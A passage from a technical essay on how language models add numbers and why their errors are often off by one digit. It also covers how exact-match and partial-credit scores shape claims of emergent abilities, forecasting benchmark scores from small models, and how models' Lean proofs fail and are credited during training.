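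Llama uses the same adder for other tasks. Asked which month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the internal result from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, which made the model output 14. When they repeated this with month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the model had the right sum in 63% of the tests. For twenty months after October, for example, it could reach 30 internally and then fail to convert this to June. Such an answer is structurally close to correct, even if the month is far from June.

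*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a shared circuit like this gives some reason to trust the model on new sums, provided the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. It also warns that a single name can hide several interacting mechanisms. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models use the same mechanism.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number representations across language models, but also finds that similar representations can function differently in different models. Finding them in two models therefore doesn't show that both add in the same way. In models trained on addition from scratch, the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether the periodic structure emerges.

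For Llama 3.1 8B, the heuristic and clock accounts seem to describe much the same mechanism at different levels, though their interpretations of it still differ. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it has not learned an algorithm in the strict sense, however it represents numbers internally.

### Wrong answers that are close in digits

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 problems that each added seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model had only a rough estimate of each sum, most of its wrong answers should have been off by small amounts. Across problems with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, which was often not the units digit. Llama produced each answer as a single token, so these errors didn't come from writing digits one at a time and getting one wrong. GPT-4o made similar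 errors when adding 20 numbers.

Levy and Geva also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. A model that relied on a sense of size should be much more accurate when comparing 121 and 821 than when comparing 121 and 122.

Reading each digit from its own circle in Llama's internal activity recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time. Reading the whole number from one large circle worked less than 1% of the time. To test whether the model uses the digit circles, the researchers rotated one digit halfway around its circle, so that 375 should become 325, and asked the model for the number plus 0. It gave exactly the intended answer in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half came close. The digit circles clearly affect the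 answer, but the model probably stores the number in other ways too.

GPT-J makes the same kind of error when adding two numbers. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry, so missed carries probably don't explain the answers that were 10 too low. They suggest that the model errs when it turns the helix representing the sum into an answer.

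The circles show why an error of 10 is so easy to make. An answer that is off by 10 has exactly the right position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and it is only 36° out on the circle with period 100. Suppose that GPT-J scores answers by adding up cosines, as in modular addition, with equal weight for all four circles:

| Error in the answer | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
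| 10 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4 |

Only the line in the helix can distinguish the right answer from one that is off by 100. Llama sometimes made this error when Feucht and colleagues copied results from questions about months into addition problems, outputting 114 instead of 14. The explanation works less well for errors of 10 in Llama, because answers off by 1 and by 10 both score about 3.1 out of 6 when the model's two extra circles are included at equal weight.

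Feucht and colleagues also caused the opposite kind of error by switching off the two neurons for odd and even sums, which moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Damaging the smallest circle therefore produces near misses in value, while misreading a large circle would produce near misses in digits.

Answers that are off by exactly 10 are strong evidence against a mechanism that only approximates, but the mechanism could still include an approximate path. If one path gets the last digit right and another misestimates the size of the sum by 10, the answer will be off by exactly 10.

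### Tests for a heuristic or an algorithm

An algorithm should keep working on inputs unlike those in training, while a heuristic may not. This is hard to test in large language models because their training data contain so much arithmetic. Levy and Geva note that Llama 3 8B correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time, although there are about $10^{14}$ such problems. The model can't have memorised them all, but a bag of heuristics could also answer sums that weren't in the training data.

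Failure on larger numbers is hard to interpret too. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a model might add correctly within one range and fail in the next because it represents the inputs differently. A sound method can also fail on longer inputs because small errors build up, as in Raju and Netrapalli's account. Success far outside the training range is therefore better evidence that a model uses an algorithm than failure is that it doesn't.

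Wrong answers can show which features of a number a model represents and which it confuses. They can also rule out explanations, as when Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected missed carries as the cause of GPT-J's errors. But different mechanisms can produce the same errors. Both the clock account and the two-path account predict answers that are off by 10. The Collatz models' wrong answers were even more regular, but still fit either a general formula or a list of cases.

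Switching off a neuron can show that a model depends on it, but not whether the neuron is part of a heuristic or an algorithm. Changing an internal quantity and correctly predicting the new answer is more informative. Feucht and colleagues changed Llama's internal sum from 7 to 6, expecting "four months after March" to give June instead of July. This often worked, but they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength. They acknowledge that these features alone may not fully control the later steps.

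The small network trained on modular addition comes closest to having a short description that predicts all its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues replaced its output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, and the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula did the task better than the network, which suggests that the network was running a slightly noisy version of it. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all.

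The descriptions of large models are much longer and less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to 4,587 GPT-J neurons with fitted periodic formulas, which preserved about 75% of the performance. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so the full description has more than 120,000. They checked the helix itself for overfitting by fitting it to 80% of the numbers and testing it on the other 20%, and the results barely changed. Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue of heuristics covers most of the important neurons but doesn't reduce them to a short rule for the answer. None of these accounts yet predicts which of the 10,000 two-digit sums GPT-J will get wrong.

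## Arithmetic scores under exact match and partial credit

The choice of scoring method can make the same progress in arithmetic look gradual or sudden. In 2022 and 2023, researchers disputed whether GPT-3 and its contemporaries had acquired arithmetic suddenly as models got larger. Current models do those sums easily, but the choice still matters on tasks where they score close to zero.

### The claim and the reply

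*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Arithmetic was one of its main examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such jumps by extrapolating from smaller models.

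*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results from Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the score creates the jump. Suppose that a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits. Then

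$$\text{exact match} = p^L, \qquad \text{average number of wrong digits} = L(1-p)$$

For five-digit answers, this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 3 points to exact match, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30. The number of wrong digits falls by 1.5 both times.

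The formula can also convert exact-match scores on the three-digit additions into digit accuracies. If every answer has three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Exact match rises by 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by 19 points per doubling between the last two. Digit accuracy rises by 19 and then 13 points per doubling, so it does not accelerate.

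Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer. Exact-match scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits, but the researchers report that the models improved smoothly on edit distance.

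They also enlarged the test set, and then even the smallest models scored above chance. A small test can easily miss above-chance accuracy this low. At a per-digit accuracy of p = 0.2, with independent errors, an evaluator would need about 9,400 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one correct five-digit answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps in the performance of small image classifiers. The classifiers improved steadily, but their progress looked sudden when a success required several correct classifications in a row.

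The GPT-3 results are stronger evidence that the choice of score affects the apparent trend than that performance improves smoothly with model size. There were only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a sudden change between those two would be hard to rule out. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute some reported cases of emergent abilities, but they don't deny that language models can have them.

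### Where the digits are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. How far this matters depends on where a model's errors fall.

Exact match is lower than the formula predicts when some digit positions are harder than others. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model got 81% of its digits right. For eight-digit answers, the formula predicts 19% exact match, but the model scored about 1% because nearly every answer had a mistake in the middle.

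When some questions are harder than others, exact match is higher than predicted. A model that answers 80% of questions perfectly and gets every digit wrong on the rest scores 80% on both digit accuracy and exact match, whereas the formula predicts an exact match of 33% for five-digit answers. The Collatz models, which learn one class of inputs at a time, are closer to this pattern. Carries also link errors within an answer, since one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

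A digit accuracy of 81% is therefore compatible with any exact-match score from 0% to 81%. An evaluator can't predict one score from the other without knowing how the wrong digits cluster within answers.

The formula also does not determine whether p itself rises smoothly. In Zhao and colleagues' addition models, the loss on each digit fell sharply when the model learned that digit. Partial credit divides such progress into several smaller steps, but each step can still be abrupt.

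### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of score explained the jumps. They agreed that exact match might hide gradual gains, but the jumps remained when they used scores that give partial credit on three tasks with written answers. These scores included BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. In simulations, both scores dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly. The three tasks are therefore poor evidence against their account.

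Wei and colleagues' measurements of cross-entropy loss, the penalty used in next-token training, are better evidence. In small LaMDA models, the loss on an arithmetic task improved with size while exact match stayed near zero, as the 2023 reply would predict. But the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where exact match began to rise sharply. Because loss is a continuous score, exact-match scoring can't explain that change.

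Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with 56 models on multiple-choice arithmetic. They used a continuous score based on the probability a model gives the right option, and it still rose sharply beyond a certain amount of training compute. When they grouped questions by difficulty, they found opposite trends in the flat stretch before the rise. As models grew, they first got better and then worse on easy questions, and first worse and then better on hard ones. The average score barely moved until models were improving on both groups.

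Wu and Lo also criticize edit distance directly. It correlated poorly with exact match and didn't separate easy questions from hard ones. However, they tested this on unscrambling words, not arithmetic, so the result shows only that edit distance can fail as a measure of progress.

Continuous scores can also improve without any gain in skill. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has 0.75. Lower is better, but neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

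Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that partly reconciles the two sides. A team led by a different Zhao trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and reversed addition, changing only the random seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but training only one model per size could show a jump. In a related experiment with language models, the two groups remained visible under a continuous score.

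A jump in exact match is thus weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but a smoother curve under another score doesn't prove that the change was gradual. Berti and colleagues cite an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that pooled thousands of models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, but the average would look gradual even if different model families jumped at different sizes.

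### The same wrong answers under different scores

Berti and colleagues also ask whether edit distance measures arithmetic skill at all. In their example, 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 is off by 7,000 but only one edit away from the right answer. The table adds other made-up answers to the same sum. Relative error here is |ln(output ÷ right answer)|, as in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

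| Answer | What is wrong | Exact match | Edits needed | Digits correct, aligned at the units | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 9723 | Off by 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.0001 |
| 9699 | Off by 25 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.003 |
| 9614 | Every carry dropped | 0 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.011 |
| 2724 | First digit wrong | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 1.27 |
| 972 | Last digit missing | 0 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 2.30 |

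If the correct answer is 9724, edit distance gives 9723, 2724 and 972 the same score, although the relative errors of 2724 and 972 are thousands of times larger than that of 9723. Relative error ranks 9699 above 9614, even though adding every column correctly but forgetting the carries gives 9614. A model that moved from rough guesses to column addition without carries could get worse on relative error while learning something useful, because none of these scores measures structural closeness.

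Zhou and colleagues point out that relative error gives most weight to the length of the answer and its leading digits, while edit distance is closer to how similar two numbers look. Relative error can also distort averages. In the table, one answer with a missing digit adds as much error as about 22,000 answers that are off by 1, so a median may be more informative than a mean.

The number of correct digits depends on how the output is aligned with the answer. *Number Cookbook* (2024) aligns whole numbers at the units digit, so 972 gets no credit, although aligning at the left would match three of the answer's four digits. In the paper's example, the right answer is 31415.92653582 and the output is 425.925535321, which gets 62% of the digits right but is too small by a factor of about 74.

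Partial credit is useful when exact match is too low to compare models. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 12 billion weights to multiply numbers of up to ten digits, and exact match stayed at zero for many lengths. Edit similarity and relative error showed that models needed fewer examples to learn when each digit was its own token than when tokens covered two or three digits. The result is more convincing because the two scores agree despite their different biases.

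### Forecasts from success rates near zero

Developers want to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. If every small model scores near zero on exact match, developers have no trend to extrapolate. They can use a smoother score, or keep exact match and make the questions easier.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, chose to make the questions easier. They showed models the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked, and checked only whether the final answer was right. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token. They then fitted one curve to all the results:

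$$\text{accuracy} = \max\!\left(F,\; L + \frac{A-L}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

C is the logarithm of the training compute, H is the amount of help, and the other letters are fitted numbers. Here L is the lower end of the curve, not the length of an answer. More help has about the same effect as a bigger model, so small models with hints show the shape of the curve that large models will follow without them. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

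In one test, the researchers used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. That model correctly answered 25.9% of the benchmark's grade-school word problems. The forecast that used hints from a stronger model was within 3 points, while a standard curve fitted to scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

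The method depends on good data. Its average forecasting error on GSM8K was 10.2 points with one training run at each size, and averaging several runs reduced it to 3.3. Only one of the five model families was built for this kind of forecasting. The hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem.

Scores on problems given with hints can also be used to rank models that almost never succeed. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One attempt per problem with a hint ranked the models about as well as five attempts without one. Ranking them by the probability they gave to the reference solutions, a form of partial credit, worked less well. On a second benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, ranking by this probability was no better than chance.

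Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, had more success with the probability of reference solutions. They used checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, to forecast pass@k on GSM8K for the one trained with the most compute. Curves based on training compute were reliable only if they included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Curves based on the reference solutions had stable parameters even with models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the two kinds of curve were about equally accurate overall, so stable parameters don't guarantee a better prediction. The checkpoints also came from a single family, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues ranked a mixed set of nearly equal models, which is probably a harder test for this measure.

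Taking more samples also helps detect rare successes. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is 63% for q = 0.1% and k = 1,000. Forecasting pass@k from fewer than k attempts is riskier. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem can't determine pass@k for k larger than n, however many problems the benchmark has.

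Suppose a model gets 1% of problems right with one attempt each. If every problem has a 1% chance of success, pass@100 is 63%. If the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, pass@100 is 1%. A single attempt per problem can't distinguish these cases, so any forecast of pass@100 from that data relies on an assumption about how difficulty varies across problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the standard ways of fitting pass@k curves predict poorly when data are limited.

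### What an evaluator should report

Exact match is the score that matters when deciding whether to use a model, because a total that is off by 1 is still wrong. Reports should include the number of test questions with the score, because a model that gets zero out of 100 right could still have a true success rate of nearly 3%.

For forecasting, an evaluator can add a measure of how far an answer is from the correct one, and give a reason for choosing that measure. Relative error suits models whose answers get closer to the true value, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments. It suits Llama 3 8B less well because its wrong sums usually have one wrong digit, which can be anywhere in the number. The evaluator should check on existing models that the measure predicts later exact-match scores, and choose it before seeing the results. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench, a large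 collection of language-model tests, has at least 220 tasks and about 40 metrics. With ten model families, that makes about 88,000 combinations, and a few will show a jump in score by chance.

Evaluations should also report results by type of input, such as the length of the numbers and how many carries a sum needs. Two models can both score 50% when one fails at random and the other fails on every sum with a carry. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models longer numbers than those in training. None of the answers to 5,000 additions was an exact match, but many followed a rule. Given 83,186,863,480 + 3, one model dropped the final 0 and answered 8,318,686,351, the correct sum of 8,318,686,348 and 3.

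## Mathematical proofs that fail at one step

When a model gets a sum wrong, an evaluator can count the correct digits. A mathematical proof has nothing similar to count, and one invalid step leaves its conclusion unproved. The proof checker Lean offers a partial substitute because it reports the step it rejects. By this measure, many of language models' failed proofs are near misses, although the rejected step isn't always the one with the mistake.

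### One proof, broken in three ways

This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
example (m n : ℕ) (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  omega
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if m and n are each twice some number, then m + n is twice some number c. The other four lines are tactics. After each one, Lean updates the goal, the statement that remains to be proved.

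| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | Introduces a number a with m = 2a | Some c satisfies m + n = 2c |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | Introduces a number b with n = 2b | Some c satisfies m + n = 2c |
| `use a + b` | Proposes a + b as the value of c | m + n = 2(a + b) |
| `omega` | Solves the goal by linear arithmetic | None, so the proof is complete |

Suppose a model writes `use a * b` in the third step instead. Lean accepts this, because a proof may propose any number as c. But the goal is now m + n = 2ab, which is false when m is 2 and n is 4. Lean reports an error only at `omega`, which can't prove a false statement. The `omega` line matches the correct proof, and the mistake is in the line above it.

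Other slips cause an error in the line that contains them. For example, `rfl` proves only equations whose two sides are equal by definition, so Lean rejects it as the last line of a proof if the goal is true but not by definition. Lean also rejects a line that cites a lemma (a previously proved result) that isn't in its library. In each case, changing one line repairs the proof.

### How proofs fail in MathAdv

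In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail in more advanced mathematics. They collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields and wrote Lean statements for 298 of them. The other 23 need definitions that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, doesn't yet have.

Many problems also have easier versions, meant to separate mathematical knowledge from skill with Lean. For example, one problem gives a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach either of two limits, and requires a proof. The direct-answer version requires only the formula, and the multiple-choice version requires picking the theorem that would be most useful.

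| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 RL | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |

The general models GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually identified which theorem to use but couldn't write the proof. Goedel-Prover, which specialises in Lean, proved as many theorems as GPT-5.4 but answered almost none of the direct questions. Its newer version, Goedel-Prover-V2, had the best score for Lean proofs, 21.9%.

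The gap between columns isn't entirely due to Lean. Only 81 problems have a direct-answer version, and a model can recall a formula without being able to prove it in any language.

Yuan and colleagues describe four common kinds of failure: leaving out part of the argument, choosing an unsuitable tactic, citing a lemma that doesn't exist, and repeating a command without making progress. They illustrate three of these with attempts at one problem about a cyclic group of order 15, which behaves like the rotations of a wheel by multiples of 24°. If x is a rotation, x³ means doing it three times, and 1 means not turning. Repeating any of these rotations fifteen times returns the wheel to its start, so x¹⁵ = 1. In the problem, exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal, and the task is to prove that x¹³ has order 3, meaning that three is the smallest number of repetitions that gives 1.

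A correct proof goes through the three possible pairs:

- If x³ = x⁵, then x² = 1. Since x¹⁵ = 1 too, x itself must be 1. But then all three powers are equal, which contradicts the assumption.
- If x⁵ = x⁹, then x⁴ = 1, and x must again be 1.
- The only remaining case is x³ = x⁹, which gives x⁶ = 1. Together with x¹⁵ = 1, this means x³ = 1. Since x isn't 1, it has order 3, and x¹³ = x¹² · x = x.

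GPT-5.4 had the right plan, which was to prove x³ = 1 and then replace x¹³ with x. But it tried to derive x³ = 1 in the case x³ = x⁵ as well, where dividing by x³ gives only x² = 1. It should have shown that this case is impossible.

Lean's error messages were about two errors that come before the faulty case, where the argument has its real gap. The first was a notation error in the step showing that x¹⁵ = 1, where GPT-5.4 had cited the right lemma but written an x after its name, although Lean fills in the x by itself. Lean also couldn't read the next line as part of the proof.

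In another attempt, GPT-5.4 only had to conclude that x has order 3, given that the order divides 3 and isn't 1. It used `omega`, which can't handle this kind of divisibility. A lemma stating that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself would have finished the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 failed in a less promising way, by using a tactic that swaps the two sides of an equation over and over.

These examples were selected, so they don't show what share of failed proofs were close to correct. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) provide partial support for the near-miss account in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. They used Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems and found that the largest sources of error were misidentified or misused Mathlib theorems and tactics.

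### The same mathematics in different words

Experts also rewrote 30 of the MathAdv problems to look different while requiring the same reasoning. Of the 14 systems tested, 11 solved more of the original problems than the rewritten ones, and the other three showed no difference. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. GPT-5.4 solved two only in their original form and one only in its rewritten form.

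Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models depend on how a problem is presented, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If wording made no difference, a split as uneven as six to none would happen about 3% of the time, so one such result among 14 systems isn't very surprising. Several systems also share an underlying model, so their results aren't independent.

The new wording can also make a problem harder. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0,0), (2,0) and (0,1) fill a certain triangle. The reworded version is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set (a shape with no dents or holes) that contains the three points. The equivalence is obvious to a mathematician, but a proof of the second version has to establish it or find it in the library. A model that fails on the reworded version may be missing one lemma, rather than relying on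 familiar phrases.

### Repairing the failed step

The MathAdv scores are far below what the best systems could do by late 2026. GPT-5.4 had 32 attempts at each theorem, but each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens and the model received no feedback from Lean. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave the models Lean's error messages for up to three turns without increasing the total number of attempts. GPT-5.4's score rose from 9.1% to 13.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 5.0% to 7.5%.

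The messages mostly helped with syntax and other local errors. Once the models had fixed those, their proofs tended to fail because they misapplied theorems or left goals unproved. Codex, an agent that runs GPT-5.4 and can search the library, proved 21 theorems that the model alone had missed. Most of these proofs were short, and only seven used a chain of three or more intermediate results.

A hint that gave the right theorem helped some models and hurt others. When Yuan and colleagues gave models the answer to the multiple-choice question, two general-purpose DeepSeek models proved more theorems, but two versions of Goedel-Prover proved far fewer.

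Requena and colleagues found a larger benefit from revision. On 100 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, extra independent attempts barely helped Claude Opus 4.5. Letting it revise its last proof using Lean's error messages helped more than anything else they tried. Notes on earlier attempts helped second most, by reducing repeated mistakes. The model can also write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. The system then reports the goal at each placeholder, so the model can fill the gaps one at a time.

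*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets a model edit a proof, read Lean's errors, search the library and try again until the proof passes or the money runs out. Using GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It also settled eight of the 236 research problems it tried from a collection of open conjectures. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours, and some needed more than a thousand rounds of revision.

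A stronger model accounts for only part of the difference from MathAdv. GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.4, solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam in the h1 program. The problems differ, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a 10% score on single-shot proofs is a poor measure of what a model can prove with feedback.

In these systems, a near miss is usually a draft that the model then repairs, which doesn't show that models go through a near-miss stage in training. MathAdv includes three successive versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which scored 1.3%, 9.1% and 11.3%, but these figures count only complete proofs, so they don't show whether the failed proofs were getting closer to correct.

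### Partial credit for valid tactics

Since Lean can locate the first error in a failed proof, training could give some credit for the steps before it. Kim and Yun tested this with GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group. They trained on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts at each.

Each proof gets an outcome reward g, which is 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Each tactic also gets a score φ, which is 1 if the proof succeeds. In a failed proof, φ is −0.05 for tactics before the first error and −0.1 for the tactic with the error and everything after it. Kim and Yun treat the tactics after the error as wrong because the model wrote them as a continuation of a broken proof.

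The two signals come together in the first token of each tactic, whose advantage is

$$A = \frac{g - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)} + \big(\varphi - \text{mean}(g)\big)$$

The other tokens get only the first term. Kim and Yun single out the first token because it is usually the tactic's name, such as `use` or `omega`, and so determines what kind of step follows.

The table works this out for two groups of four attempts:

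| Where the tactic stands | Score φ | Advantage if one attempt succeeds | Advantage if all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | 1 | +2.48 | – |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.1 | −0.93 | −0.10 |

The partial credit is therefore a slightly smaller penalty. Training still makes the valid tactics in a failed proof less likely, but by a little less than the invalid ones. The scores matter most when all four attempts fail, because binary reward then provides no signal. Since both scores for failed proofs are negative, training does not reward the model for padding a hopeless proof with valid steps.

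Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a model with seven billion weights, and tested it on two benchmarks: MiniF2F, which contains competition problems, and ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics. These are the results with 64 attempts per problem:

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Binary reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
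| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |

Using both signals raised the MiniF2F score by 2.5 points, about half of which came from binary reward alone. ProofNet showed no gain, although the score with 32 attempts per problem rose from 17.2% to 18.6%. Training may have made the model more reliable on theorems it could already prove, without enabling it to prove new ones. For a second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, all gains over the starting model were under 1.5 points.

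In the version in the table's last row, a valid step in a failed proof gets the same score as an invalid one, so the model gets no credit for coming close. This version still kept most of the gain on MiniF2F, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the version with graded scores (57.7% against 57.1%). On ProofNet it did about a point worse. Much of the benefit on MiniF2F must therefore come from something other than credit for near misses. One possible source is the extra weight on the first token of each tactic, since spreading the same credit over all the tokens reduced the MiniF2F score from 59.2% to 57.8%.

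If Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check a proof, the outcome reward and the tactic scores are all 0, so a proof that is too slow to check is penalised less than one that Lean checks and rejects. Even so, the average proof length stayed stable during training.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A proof attempt by Kim and Yun's own trained model shows how valid tactics can lead nowhere. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find every function f from whole numbers to whole numbers such that, for all a and b,

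$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$$

The solutions are f(z) = 0 and f(z) = 2z + c for any constant c. The model began by correctly substituting nine pairs of numbers for a and b, such as 0 and 0, 0 and 1, and 2 and 2. It then called `omega` to finish the proof, and Lean rejected that step.

No number of such substitutions would have been enough, because each one concerns only a few values of f, while the claim is about all of them. A useful step keeps b general. Putting a = 1 gives f(2) + 2f(b) = f(f(b + 1)). Putting a = 0 and replacing b with b + 1 gives f(0) + 2f(b + 1) = f(f(b + 1)). The right-hand sides are the same, so

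$$f(b+1) - f(b) = \frac{f(2) - f(0)}{2}$$

The difference between neighbouring values of f is constant, so f is a straight line. Substituting a straight line into the original equation leaves only the two stated solutions.

Under the tactic scores, the nine useless substitutions get −0.05 each and only the final `omega` gets −0.1. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their method can't detect steps that are valid but unproductive. The loop that kept swapping the two sides of an equation would get the same smaller penalty at each step, as long as the swap was valid.

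Sometimes the scores penalise the wrong line. In the proof about even numbers, the mistaken `use a * b` would get −0.05, while the `omega` after it, which did not cause the error, would get −0.1. In GPT-5.4's proof about the cyclic group, every step from the misplaced x onwards would count as an error, although the idea behind that step was right.

A better measure of progress would be the chance that the model can complete the proof from its current step. Kim and Yun use this idea to motivate their scores. A valid step can lower this chance, although in their simplified account the chance rises with every valid step and drops to zero at the first error. Suppose that half of the model's possible next steps are useful and lead to a proof 80% of the time, 40% are valid but lead nowhere, and 10% are errors. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, before the step, and it falls to zero after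 either an error or a valid step that leads nowhere.

Earlier work on mathematics in ordinary language directly estimated the chance that a step leads to a correct solution, by having a model finish the solution many times from each step and counting the successes. Lean's feedback avoids this extra sampling, but it measures only whether a step is valid. Kim and Yun present their account as a guide for designing rewards and don't claim that it guarantees the best policy.

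### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and most language models learned mathematics from such proofs. Lean can't check one of these proofs until somebody translates it into formal code, so a mathematician usually has to read it, which takes time and often expert knowledge of the field.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human experts graded models' written solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Most models earned less than 5% of the points, although some of them did very well in competitions that ask only for a final number. A few months later, in July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders gave their proofs, written in ordinary language, enough points for a gold medal. The two results show how quickly the best written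 proofs improved, but they don't measure one model's progress because the models, problems and graders were all different.

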